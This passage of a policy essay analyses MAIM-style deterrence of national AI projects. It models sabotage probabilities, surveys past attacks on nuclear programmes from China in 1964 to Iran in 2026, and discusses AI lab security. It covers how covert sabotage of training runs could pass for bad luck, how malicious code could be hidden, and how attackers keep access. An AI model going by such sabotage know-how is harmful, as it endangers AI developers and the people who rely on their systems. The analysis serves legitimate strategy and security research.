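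David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique of MAIM, reaches the same conclusion without calculating it. He argues that merely postponing lasting dominance is unlikely to deter a state that believes its existence is at stake, so the threatener would have to rely on punishment instead. If the builder's G is 1,000, the P needed with a two-year delay is about 1,640.

The threatener may value the delay far more than the builder minds it. If the threatener needs two years to catch up, an attack that delays the project by two years might give it nearly everything it wanted, so s is high by the threatener's standards, while the builder loses only 19. The builder then has good reason to carry on even though the threatener has good reason to attack. Delaney counts a sabotage campaign as effective if it sets American AI back by at least six months. At 10 per cent a year, the builder would lose about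 5 per cent of the prize from a six-month delay.

A discount rate of 10 per cent is reasonable if the prize will still be there later, but much too low if a competitor is about to overtake the builder. If each year of delay took 70 per cent of the prize's remaining value, two years would take 91 per cent, which is close to failure. Wildeford and Delaney described China in 2025 as only about six months behind the United States, and a two-year setback could easily put a country with a six-month lead behind its rival. But a threatener that close behind has less reason to fear domination, so it may be less willing to attack.

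Sabotage can also reduce the value of a project that finishes on time. Delaney suggests that China might hide malicious code in an American training run, or claim to have done so, and leave the Americans unable to trust their own system with military work. For a builder that wants AI mainly for military power, this might be worse than a delay. Claiming sabotage without proof is easy, but a builder with good records of its training runs might not believe it.

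### What a threat can do short of stopping the project

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. They assume, for the sake of argument, that a builder will go ahead no matter what. They say threats would still slow it down, because it would have to spend heavily on protection even if nobody attacked. Threats tied to especially risky methods would also steer it towards safer ones.

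In the worked case, the threat creates a 32 per cent chance of losing a prize worth 100. The builder's average loss is 32, so it would pay up to that amount for perfect protection, more than three times the cost of the project itself. If chips or engineers are scarce, moving them into protection slows the project, but a rich government might add to the budget instead. Protection that works also weakens the next threat.

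The argument about safer methods is stronger. Suppose the builder could use a slower, safer method that brings 60 instead of 100, costs the same 10 and provokes no attack. Without a threat, the builder does better with the risky method, which has an expected gain of 90 against 50. Under the threat, the risky method is worth 58, and a P of 15 would make the builder switch to the safer one. Persuading it to stop altogether would take a P of 103.

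The threatener can steer the builder in this way only if it can tell from outside which method the builder is using. If it attacked safe and risky projects alike, the builder would have no reason to switch to a safer one. MIRI observes that AI systems tend to improve at everything together, so a cautious project may look much like a reckless one to a foreign intelligence service. Hendrycks and Khoja propose deterring intelligence recursion, which would involve a large fleet of AI systems doing research without people. Such a fleet is at least more distinctive than a powerful new model.

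They also claim, less convincingly, that if a builder dismisses demands for transparency and fortifies its project, other states will have ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions. But a builder that merely fears attack would fortify too. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening American AI infrastructure as part of a strategy of restraint, in which each country also promises not to attack the other's AI projects. A threatener that interprets such precautions as preparation for conquest could easily be wrong.

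### Leaders who dislike gambling

Governments may not decide based on average outcomes alone. Many people would refuse an even chance of winning 100 or losing 80, even though they would gain on average. MIRI accepts that states are often averse to risk in this way, and that a high chance of losing a massive investment or starting an escalation might deter leaders even if going ahead had the higher expected value.

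Caution among the builder's leaders makes a threat of severe punishment more effective, but it adds little to a threat that would only waste their investment. If the leaders count every loss double, the P needed to deter them falls from 103 to about 63. Without punishment, however, the builder can lose at most its investment of 10, so sabotage alone would deter the leaders only if they weighed losses more than nineteen times as heavily as gains.

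Caution can also favour continuing. Leaders who believe that a rival will dominate them if they stop may see stopping as the riskier choice. MIRI notes that deep uncertainty about AI might make states hold back, but might also feed worst-case thinking and lead them to take risks to avoid a doom they consider inevitable. The involvement of private companies may also favour continuing, because a government can let their work go on by doing nothing, while stopping it requires a decision that might lose the country its lead.

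Delaney gives reasons to expect the United States to back down. The American public has shown little interest in dominating other countries through AI, but would care a lot about avoiding nuclear war. The government could also say that it was slowing down for its own safety reasons, which would be less humiliating than yielding to a threat. But hawks might win the argument by calling any concession weak. Delaney puts the chance that the United States would back down at about 60 per cent, assuming that China already feared losing nearly all its power and had begun attacking. This estimate is a personal judgement, and it applies to a builder that can see real attacks under way. A builder facing only threats would presumably be less likely to yield.

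### Leaving something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) showed how an uncertain threat could work better than a certain one. He called this kind of threat "the threat that leaves something to chance". The threatener starts something that may end in disaster for both sides and doesn't fully control whether it does.

The History News Network explains the idea with two people tied together near the edge of a cliff. Both go free when one gives in, and the other wins a large prize. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die, but one can dance closer and closer to the edge. A threat to take a 60 per cent chance of falling may be believable, and the person willing to run the greater risk wins.

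Suppose that the threatener and the builder would each lose 1,000 in a war, and that the builder expects to gain 90 from its project if nothing goes wrong. The threatener gains 100 if the builder stops. If refusal is certain to lead to war, the threat is worth making only when the threatener is more than 91 per cent sure that the builder will give in. If refusal carries a 10 per cent chance of war, the average loss to each side is 100. That is still more than the 90 the builder hopes to gain, but the threatener now needs to be only more than 50 per cent sure.

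Schelling's threat deters through the risk of a disaster that both sides dread. A 30 per cent chance that a cyberattack will wreck an AI project does not by itself create that risk. If the attack fails, the builder keeps the project, and if it works, the builder loses little more than it would have given up by stopping. Doubt about whether sabotage will succeed therefore does not deter in the way Schelling described. Sabotage may still do so if its wider consequences are uncertain, for instance because malicious code could spread from a data centre to hospitals or a strike could set off a wider war.

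The danger must also be partly outside the threatener's control. Once the builder has refused to stop, a threatener with a free choice would rather back out than accept a 10 per cent chance of war with nothing to gain. Forces on high alert and officers under pressure can create such a danger without anyone deciding to start a war. Limited sabotage, on the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder, can also create it, since the builder might mistake it for a more serious attack.

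Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. But they think either might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly.

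A threat of this kind is therefore most believable late in a project, when the builder is harder to deter because it has spent most of the money and is close to success. The builder can also raise the risk of war itself, for example by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage. Whether the threat works then depends on which government is more willing to risk a war.

### Deliberate ambiguity

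Some threateners prefer to leave the builder unsure what they will do. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst, observed that carrying out a threat is usually costly or irrational, so threats are implausible from the start. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) lists four remedies. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that it loses by backing down, use deliberate ambiguity to make the victim unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do, or appear to be irrational.

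Uncertainty about a threatener's strength mainly helps weak threateners. A threatener with an s of 0.3 is too weak for an attack to be worthwhile. A builder that knew this would expect no attack and would ignore any punishment attached to one. If the builder has to guess between 0.2 and 0.7, its expected gain drops from 90 to 58, and a P of 103 would deter it even though the threatener would never have attacked. The same uncertainty hurts a threatener with an s of 0.6, because a builder that knew the true value would give in to a P of only 30.

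In many disputes, a state that stayed vague about its capabilities would reveal its weakness, because a strong state would show its strength. Cyber weapons are an exception because showing them can ruin them. Even a strong threatener therefore keeps quiet, so the builder cannot take silence as a sign of weakness.

A threat can still deter when its red line is ambiguous. Delaney points out that nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew it could fly anywhere unpunished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare such threats with legal terms like "reasonable", which restrain people despite having no precise definition. They admit that a line can be too vague to shape a rival's expectations, and give "AGI" as an example. They propose that governments clarify their limits through continuing talks.

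The comparison with aircraft leaves out the chance that the response fails. A pilot who strays too far may doubt that NATO will fire, but has little doubt about what a missile would do. The builder of an AI project can doubt both that the attack will come and that it will work. Vagueness about the will to attack weakens a threat much less when everyone agrees that the attack would be devastating.

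*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that the threat of sabotage alone could still lead countries to police their own projects and avoid provocative work, although it expresses considerable uncertainty about how likely or stable this would be. For this restraint to last, officials would have to keep taking the threat seriously.

Repeated warnings can make deterrence harder. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so American leaders might mistake a serious threat for another bluff. Each empty warning might also convince a builder that the threatener has little faith in its weapons. If the builder lowered the top of its range for s from 0.7 to 0.5, a would fall from 0.57 to 0.28, and the P needed to deter it would rise from 103 to about 278.

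## What do past attacks on nuclear programmes show?

The values of s used so far are invented, because there is no record of states sabotaging each other's AI projects from which to estimate them. Nuclear weapons programmes are the closest comparison. They too promised a great advantage to whoever finished, and rivals have repeatedly considered stopping them by force. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear facilities since 1941, as well as attacks that governments considered and dropped. In the best-known raids the bombs hit what the pilots aimed at, but the country attacked later rebuilt, or something important turned out to have been elsewhere.

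### China in 1963 and 1964

John F. Kennedy thought China's first nuclear test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s. According to the head of his disarmament agency, he would muse about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities, since "they've only got a couple". In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) used declassified documents to show that his government took the idea much further.

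The Americans were unsure how many nuclear facilities China had. In December 1960 their intelligence agencies called their evidence "fragmentary". China had announced nothing, concealed its plants' purpose with names like Plant 404, and built important ones so far inland that American spy planes had trouble reaching them. With so little evidence, analysts assumed China would use plutonium for its first bomb, as every earlier nuclear power had.

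On 31 July 1963 a senior Pentagon official asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to plan a conventional attack that would cause the "severest impact and delay" to China's nuclear programme. The plan, ready in mid-December, needed a great many flights, which is probably why the chiefs proposed looking into a nuclear attack as well. Taiwan offered commandos. Its security chief, Chiang Ching-kuo, reported that CIA officials thought a raid feasible, but Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou without being shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. The columnist Stewart Alsop was more confident, writing in the *Saturday Evening Post* that attacking the programme was a "technically easy problem".

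In a secret study of April 1964, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, assessed the options for attacking China's nuclear programme. He found that an American air raid would need too many flights to destroy the targets completely, and that the United States had no agents in China who could sabotage them. Taiwan could not carry out an air raid alone, and a 100-man sabotage team could badly damage a plant but not destroy it. Even a successful attack would only "buy some time", perhaps four or five years, and China would probably rebuild underground behind stronger air defences. It might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson had argued earlier that a nuclear-armed China would stay cautious and would not change the balance of power in Asia.

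In terms of the attack threshold, he put s low and K high, and he made B smaller than Kennedy had supposed. The United States did not attack, but because all three values weighed against attacking, we can't conclude from this case that doubt about success prevented it. The Soviet Union had also refused to take part, and President Lyndon Johnson faced an election. A September 1964 memorandum, which Burr and Richelson (2001) published in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, records that Johnson's advisers opposed an unprovoked American attack but still saw possibilities for joint action with Moscow.

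Robert Johnson had also warned that the Americans might not have found all the targets, and the problem was worse than he knew. He thought the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was "incomplete and possibly incompleteable", but it had already produced weapons-grade uranium in January. On 26 August American intelligence predicted that China would lack the plutonium to test a bomb before the end of the year. China exploded a uranium bomb on 16 October. The site Johnson thought a sabotage team could conceivably destroy was at Baotou, where analysts suspected there was a plutonium reactor, and a raid there would have left the Lanzhou plant intact.

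### Osirak and the Syrian reactor

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. The thesis *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* recounts that Israel had first tried to delay the project through diplomatic pressure. Many people consider the attack the model of a successful strike. According to a passage on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, it halted Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions "forever, as it turned out".

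Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that Israel's raid on the Osiraq reactor delayed Iraq much, partly because the reactor was not well equipped to make plutonium. If he is right, Israel destroyed its target but gained little time.

Malfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, drew on new Iraqi sources and reached a more mixed verdict. The raid led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme, but it also forced the country onto a harder and slower technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, yet within ten years it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear capability. According to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, the programme's extent surprised the United Nations inspectors who arrived after the 1991 Gulf War.

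There is no good estimate of how long the raid set Iraq back, and there may never be one, because it depends on what Saddam would have done with a working reactor. If Iraq had no weapons programme in 1981, as Braut-Hegghammer's evidence suggests, there was no programme to delay. The raid then took away one possible means of building a bomb but gave the government a stronger wish to have one.

This exposes a weakness in the attack threshold calculation, which counted F, the harm to the threatener from facing an alerted and angrier rival, only if the attack failed. At Osirak the attack succeeded and Israel got the angrier rival anyway. If the threatener suffers F whether or not the attack succeeds, the threshold becomes (K + F)/B, which rises from 0.42 to 0.50 in the first case.

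The Syrian case is more favourable to the attacker. *Seeking the Bomb*, a book on how states pursue nuclear weapons, describes how Syria did so secretly while it was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in otherwise good standing. Israeli aircraft destroyed Syria's North Korean-built reactor in 2007. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor and cleared the site, and Israel did not admit to the raid for more than ten years. This silence probably kept K low, since a government that denies a loss has little reason to retaliate for it.

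Amos Yadlin, who flew in the 1981 raid on Iraq's reactor and headed Israeli military intelligence during the 2007 strike on Syria's, has claimed that neither country ever fully resumed its programme. That is hard to reconcile with what inspectors found in Iraq in 1991, though it seems to be true of Syria. But Syria had got its reactor from abroad and fell into civil war four years after the strike, so it is a poor guide to how a rival with its own engineers and industry would respond.

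### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the only case here in which the attacker used code instead of explosives. Its makers knew the Natanz plant in detail, down to the industrial controllers that ran the centrifuges. The United States and Israel, which are usually suspected of the attack, have never officially acknowledged it, so neither has publicly said what it expected the attack to achieve.

MIRI estimates that Stuxnet damaged about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, which fits reasonably well with the failure rates that Vićić and colleagues cite. Iran replaced the broken machines and continued to enrich uranium. Stuxnet failed to stop the programme, but it may have been worth the effort as a low-risk way to slow the work and confuse the people running it.

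The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in a 2013 article that Stuxnet contradicts the popular idea of cyberwar as a cheap weapon for the weak. He thought the complexity of building it showed that cyber offence is harder, and defence more feasible, than people generally assumed. He also concluded that such operations appeal most to states when deterrence is holding, because an open attack would be too dangerous. A state trying to deter a nuclear-armed rival's AI project would be in that position.

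### Iran since June 2025

The United States and Israel probably knew Iran's enrichment plants better than most attackers know their targets when they struck in June 2025. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, had been conducting inspections in Iran almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In a twelve-day war, the two countries destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating. The American strikes hit Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan.

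American officials then disagreed about what the bombs had done. President Donald Trump called the programme "obliterated". An early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked within days, put the delay at a few months. In July the Pentagon's spokesman said the delay was one to two years, probably closer to two.

The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say*, a Reuters report from May 2026, gives the estimate the intelligence agencies settled on. Before the strikes, they thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. Afterwards, they thought it would need nine months to a year. Taking the middle of each range, the strikes added about six months.

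These assessments conflict less than they seem to, because "damage" can mean several things. The enrichment halls may be in ruins, as the president said, and might take years to rebuild, but Iran could still be less than a year from a bomb if the most important material survived. The intelligence estimate also covers only the time Iran would need after deciding to build a weapon. About ten months after the strikes, that estimate was still nine months to a year. The programme may therefore have lost more than six months of calendar time, although this could be partly because Iran was not rushing for a bomb.

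The most important material is about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which would take little further work to bring to the 90 per cent needed for weapons. The IAEA estimates that it would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The agency believes about half was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, but has been unable to check. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst quoted in the Reuters report, thinks the uranium is probably in deep underground sites that American bombs cannot penetrate.

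On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump gave the nuclear programme as a main reason for the war, but the American strikes concentrated on conventional forces, the leadership and the arms industry. Israel did hit nuclear targets, including a uranium-processing plant in late March. After two months the estimate of Iran's time to a bomb had not changed. Some analysts said this was because there were few major nuclear targets that aircraft could easily and safely destroy. Officials considered sending troops to fetch the uranium instead. The intense fighting wound down in April, though attacks across the Gulf continued into November.

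The delay could be longer than the agencies think, because Israel has also killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former United Nations inspector, told Reuters that know-how "certainly can be destroyed", even though knowledge can't be bombed. He believes the killings make it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work.

By November 2026 the inspectors could confirm very little. Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the Bushehr power plant was the only Iranian site they had visited since the 2025 strikes. They could not verify the 440 kg, or about 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium. Iran had also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, just before the war. Inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, and more than a year later the agency still did not know exactly where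 it was.

The attack itself had therefore made the damage harder to assess. Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president is threatening its nuclear sites, and it accuses the two attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. The United States now offers up to $20 million for information about the programme, much of which it could read in the IAEA's reports before June 2025.

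Iran has kept digging. The Times of Israel's *Iran said racing to build underground facility between key nuclear sites* (2026) describes satellite images of a new tunnel complex begun in December 2025, six months after the first strikes. Albright's institute calls the speed of construction unusual, but it does not know what the site is for and cannot rule out a nuclear purpose. The Pentagon has also hurried to test munitions that may reach deeper than the bombs it used in 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran's Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump's military options* (2026).

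In an article about Iran written years before these wars, Braut-Hegghammer asked what an attacker would do with the time it had gained. She saw three options: more strikes, containment and regime change. Eight months after the June 2025 attack, the United States and Israel struck again. Under the definition of s used here, whether the June attack succeeded depends on what they wanted the time for. If they needed a year to negotiate a settlement, the attack may have succeeded and they failed to use the time, but it did not succeed if they wanted to keep Iran from ever having a bomb.

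### Why states attack anyway

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps tested competing explanations for why states attack nuclear programmes, using all the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered it. States were more likely to attack if they believed that the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways, and they would then accept serious consequences. Neither fear of retaliation nor the prospect of international condemnation deterred attackers.

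In the threshold formula, a large B therefore tends to outweigh K. China in 1964 fits the pattern. One White House official noted that if a nuclear-armed China would remain "basically cautious", the United States had less incentive to attack it. For AI, this suggests that a builder should worry less about how much an attack would hurt the attacker and more about how frightening its project looks. But most of the states that were bombed could not hit back very hard, so I would not rely heavily on this finding when the target is a great power.

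Whether the strikes work is a separate dispute, which Kreps and Fuhrmann take up in their companion study, *Attacking the Atom*. The earlier articles they cite there, with titles such as "The Osirak Fallacy" and "Preemption Paradox", give an idea of how sceptical much of the literature had become. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, concludes that the evidence does not support claims that air strikes always produce the desired results. Limited strikes may halt a programme temporarily, but a state with advanced nuclear skills may respond by trying harder. The brief also warns that an attack can drive the work underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

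This last danger is easy to miss in a formula. An attacker who knows that a strike failed can try something else, but one who wrongly thinks it succeeded may stop looking for signs that the programme continues, as some outsiders did with Iraq in the 1980s.

### Has a threat alone ever stopped a programme?

MAIM depends on threats working, ideally without being carried out, and the nuclear record offers little evidence that they do. Israel's diplomatic pressure did not stop Osirak. American pressure helped to start China's programme. Mao Zedong authorised it in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan, and felt vindicated when the Americans put nuclear weapons on Taiwan in 1958. The Joint Chiefs admitted in 1963 that there was "no guarantee" that force would get China even to accept a ban on nuclear tests.

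The best candidates for states that gave up nuclear weapons work out of fear of attack come from 2003, the year the United States invaded Iraq. Libya agreed that December to give up its nuclear weapons programme. American intelligence agencies and the IAEA say that Iran halted its work on a warhead the same year, although Israel contends that Iran secretly kept important parts of the effort. The timing suggests that fear played some role, but Libya also wanted to escape sanctions and had been negotiating for months. Besides, the attack that either government had reason to fear in 2003 was an invasion that would remove it from power, which in Snyder's terms is a very severe form of punishment. So neither case shows a state giving up its programme because someone might bomb its laboratories.

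Events in 2026 came closer to a direct test. Pickaxe Mountain is a tunnel complex about 2 km south of Natanz that the United States did not strike in June 2025. *What is Pickaxe Mountain* (Yeung, 2026) reports that Israel believes Iran has stored uranium and advanced centrifuges there. Trump said in July that the United States would hit the area "very probably pretty soon", and he repeated the threat in September and twice in November. On 26 November he named it as the first target if strikes resumed, and said he could tell the Iranians so because they could do nothing about it (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible en cas de reprise des frappes*, 2026).

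Announcing the target did not weaken the bombs, though it might have weakened a cyber weapon. It is unclear whether the threat worked. Trump said that the United States had seen no real activity at the site, but satellite analysts have seen more traffic on the surrounding roads than at any time since work began in 2020, and cannot tell whether there are centrifuges inside. Iran says there is no nuclear work there. If that is true, the threat may be the reason, or Iran may never have planned any. Iran also cites the warnings as its reason for keeping inspectors out, and after four months without a strike, they may be starting to lose credibility.

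All this evidence probably makes threats look less effective than they are. A government that decides against a nuclear programme because it expects an attack has no reason to say so, and historians may never learn of the decision.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Governments run nuclear weapons programmes, whereas private companies build most of the leading AI systems and sell access to them. These companies announce new data centres to attract customers and investors, while a Chinese official in 1960 would have used a code number to conceal a nuclear site. A threatener should therefore find it easier to list the buildings than Kennedy's analysts did, but may find it just as hard to learn what is happening inside them. K is also higher because the same data centre may serve hospitals, banks and foreign firms, and a strike on it would harm people with no part in the project, perhaps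 including some in the threatener's own country.

The second difference is that a model can be copied. Iran's uranium is a physical stock of 440 kg. The attackers have lost track of it, but if they found and removed it, Iran would need a long time to make more. A company can copy a trained model's weights to another site, so destroying one building may not deprive it of the model. Chips are more like centrifuges, since the builder has to manufacture or buy each one. The nuclear record is therefore a better guide to attacks on compute than to attacks on the model itself. Even so, a builder that lost its chips but kept its weights would not have to start over.

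The greatest difference is that a state trying to stop an American or Chinese AI project would face a nuclear-armed target from the start. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel or the United States bombed them. China had none in 1963, and once it had tested one, senior American officials no longer considered an attack viable unless China first committed some major act of aggression. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge a preventive war over AGI unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state would be more likely to start such a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. For a state that is behind and threatening a nuclear-armed builder, Stuxnet, which affected about one centrifuge in nine, is probably a more realistic precedent than Osirak.

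## How reliably could a cyberattack stop an AI project?

Stuxnet's makers wanted to break centrifuges. Hackers who get into an AI project might want to steal information, degrade a training run or disable a facility, and success means something different for each of these goals.

Theft succeeds if the thief gets something useful, such as a model's weights or the research behind them. It doesn't slow the builder down, so by itself it adds nothing to s, although it may help the threatener catch up or choose what to sabotage. Sabotage of a training run succeeds if it makes the finished model much later or much worse. An attack that disables a facility, by stopping its computers or their power and cooling, succeeds only if the builder takes a long time to restart it or move the work elsewhere.

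Hendrycks and colleagues call preparing cyberattacks on AI data centres a "tame" problem, meaning one with well-defined boundaries and criteria for success. That is roughly right for theft, because thieves can inspect what they have taken, although Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies could make them doubt whether a stolen model is safe to use by announcing, truthfully or not, that it contains hidden backdoors. The label fits sabotage poorly, because success depends on how long the attack delays the project, which the attacker may never find out.

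### Could sabotage pass for bad luck?

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that sabotage would be easy, first because AI companies have weak security. Hendrycks and colleagues think a single undisclosed flaw in a messaging service or a phone would be enough to spy on most AI companies' projects. They add that training is unpredictable, since the same recipe can produce different results even when nothing is wrong. Developers may therefore blame a sabotaged model's poor performance on bad luck, which would let the saboteur avoid a diplomatic crisis.

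MIRI replies that developers lose only time if they return to a saved copy or shut off the affected machines. They could plausibly notice interference long before a run ends.

The delay from a cyberattack depends mainly on how long the damage goes unnoticed, and an attacker who does more damage is likely to be noticed sooner. Suppose a training run lasts 100 days, the engineers save a copy of the model every day, and sabotage begins on day 40. If they notice on day 50 and need 15 days to find and remove the cause, they lose 10 days of training and 15 days of repairs, or 25 in all. If they notice only at the end, they lose 60 days of training and the same 15 days of repairs, or 75 in all. Even the longer delay is less than half of the six months that Delaney would count as effective.

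MIRI's argument depends on the engineers knowing when the tampering began. If they can't tell, they may have to start over, and if they never find the cause, the next run may fail too. They will also miss any tampering that doesn't affect what they measure, and hidden malicious code of the kind Delaney describes might leave every test score unchanged.

Sabotage can pass for bad luck only within limits. Suppose 40 per cent of training runs disappoint without interference. One sabotaged run would then look normal, but a builder that often has disappointing runs must already know how to recover from them. Three in a row would happen by chance only about 6 per cent of the time, and the builder would start looking for another explanation. Sabotage is therefore easiest to hide when it does no more harm than the project's ordinary failures. These limits are weaker for the largest models, because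 a builder may train too few of them for a pattern to appear.

MIRI has the stronger case in doubting that covert sabotage would stop a project, though Hendrycks and colleagues may well be right that it could slow one down cheaply. Abecassis, MIRI's author, says he has not yet come across a scenario in which unrestricted espionage, cyberwarfare or even missile strikes halted AI development. But his evidence comes from the tabletop exercises mentioned earlier, whose results depend partly on how resilient the organisers assume AI projects to be.

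### What the attacker cannot see

If training is unpredictable enough to hide sabotage from the builder, it also hides the results from the saboteur. Suppose the attacker gives its operation a 30 per cent chance of working, and then learns that the builder's new model is late. If successful sabotage always causes a delay, and 40 per cent of projects would have been late anyway, the chance that the sabotage worked is

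0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.52

The attacker knows the project is late, as it wanted, but the chance that its operation caused the delay is little better than even. It needs to know the cause to decide what to do next. The same method might work again if the operation caused the delay, but if the builder was merely unlucky, the method failed and the project may be back on schedule within weeks.

The builder can make it harder for the attacker to tell whether the sabotage worked. Engineers who discover the tampering could pretend not to have noticed, let the attacker watch the spoiled run continue, and train the real model somewhere else. Even without deception, the attacker may not know that a second team exists. If the attacker thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that another team will finish the work anyway, s, the chance that the attack stops the project, falls from 0.3 to 0.24.

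The attacker also cannot be sure that its access to the builder's systems still works. Testing the access risks discovery, but without a test the attacker will not find out until the day of the attack. If the attacker is 80 per cent confident that the access will work when needed, s falls again, from 0.24 to about 0.19. This is below the threshold of 0.21 for an untraced cyberattack in the earlier examples, so the two doubts together are enough to make an otherwise attractive operation not worth attempting.

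### Secret attacks and public threats

Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage the other to be common knowledge. They also recommend expanding the range of available cyberattacks, and see an advantage in those that leave few signs of intrusion. These recommendations conflict, because attacks that nobody can recognise do little to convince the builder that the other side is ready to sabotage its project.

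On the figures used above, a builder would learn little from a secret attack. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that a rival is sabotaging its training runs, and that each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of working. A disappointing run is then 58 per cent likely if there is a saboteur and 40 per cent likely if there isn't. After one such run, the builder should raise its estimate that there is a saboteur to only 59 per cent. After three, the estimate would reach 75 per cent, but the builder might have finished the project by then.

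The threatener could claim responsibility afterwards, but any rival could do the same for a model that had failed by itself, and proving the claim would reveal how the threatener got in. Claiming responsibility also invites retaliation. If that raises K from 5 to 30, the threshold for attacking rises from 0.21 to 0.42, so a threatener with an s of 0.3 would attack only if it could stay anonymous.

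MIRI asks why, apart from export controls, no one has yet seen threats or sabotage meant to stop AI progress. Perhaps no government is worried enough yet, or perhaps some sabotage has happened and the victims blamed their own engineers. Neither possibility would do much to persuade a builder that a threat was real.

### Trying again

A threatener that fails once can try again. If each attempt independently has a 0.3 chance of stopping a project, three attempts have about a 0.66 chance of succeeding at least once. But after a failed attack, the builder will probably search its systems and may find access that the threatener was saving for later.

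If every failure has a 50 per cent chance of exposing all the remaining access, the threatener makes its second attempt with probability 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35, and its third with probability 0.35 × 0.35. Its overall chance of success is

0.3 + (0.35 × 0.3) + (0.35² × 0.3) = 0.44

The table compares this with other assumptions.

| What links the three attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
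| Nothing | 0.66 |
| An even chance that one defence defeats all three | 0.47 |
| Each failure has an even chance of exposing the rest | 0.44 |
| The first failure cuts the chance of each later attempt to 0.05 | 0.37 |
| The first failure exposes everything | 0.30 |

In the second row, the threatener's 0.3 reflects ignorance about the builder. There is a 0.5 chance that the builder has a defence that makes every attempt fail. If it doesn't, each attempt has a 0.6 chance of working. The overall chance that a single attempt works is still 0.3, but repetition helps only if the builder lacks the defence, in which case three attempts have a 0.94 chance of at least one success. Much of the uncertainty about s is probably of this kind. For example, the threatener may not know whether the builder has good backups, and if the builder does have them, attacking three times won't overcome them.

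Launching all three attacks at once would prevent the failure of one from exposing the others before they began. But the attacks would be harder to pass off as bad luck, and they would use up access that the threatener might need against the next project.

Repeated attacks are even less promising if each success causes only a short delay. If a successful attack delays the builder by two months and the threatener needs a six-month delay, three attacks must succeed. Even if the threatener makes ten independent attempts, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least three successes is only 62 per cent, and few builders would let the same saboteur try ten times.

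### How secure are the AI companies?

The chance of getting into a project depends heavily on who is trying. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels for AI developers by the attackers each level could plausibly keep out. The first level covers amateurs, the third criminal syndicates and insiders, and the fifth top-priority operations by the most capable states. The levels rank attackers but do not give their success rates. They also concern the theft of weights, and a developer that protected its weights perfectly could still lose the electricity supply to its data centre.

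Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that information security could keep out a superpower. They say that blocking every route for espionage could take years of extreme focus. At most American AI companies, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect that removing them would drive talent abroad. They recommend protecting models against terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders instead. This recommendation fits well with MAIM, which works only if rival states can still reach one another's projects.

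In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) go further and claim that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. The two work at Gladstone AI, an American firm, and spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including laboratory staff and former state hackers. In an earlier investigation, insiders had told them that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights. One former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company tolerated weak security because strengthening it might mean losing the lead. Harris and Harris acknowledge that most laboratories have since improved their security somewhat, but do not think they have done enough.

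Chinese factories make important data-centre components, which someone could tamper with before delivery for surveillance or sabotage. A builder that replaced all its software might still be running it on compromised hardware, and moving production of these components to the United States would take years.

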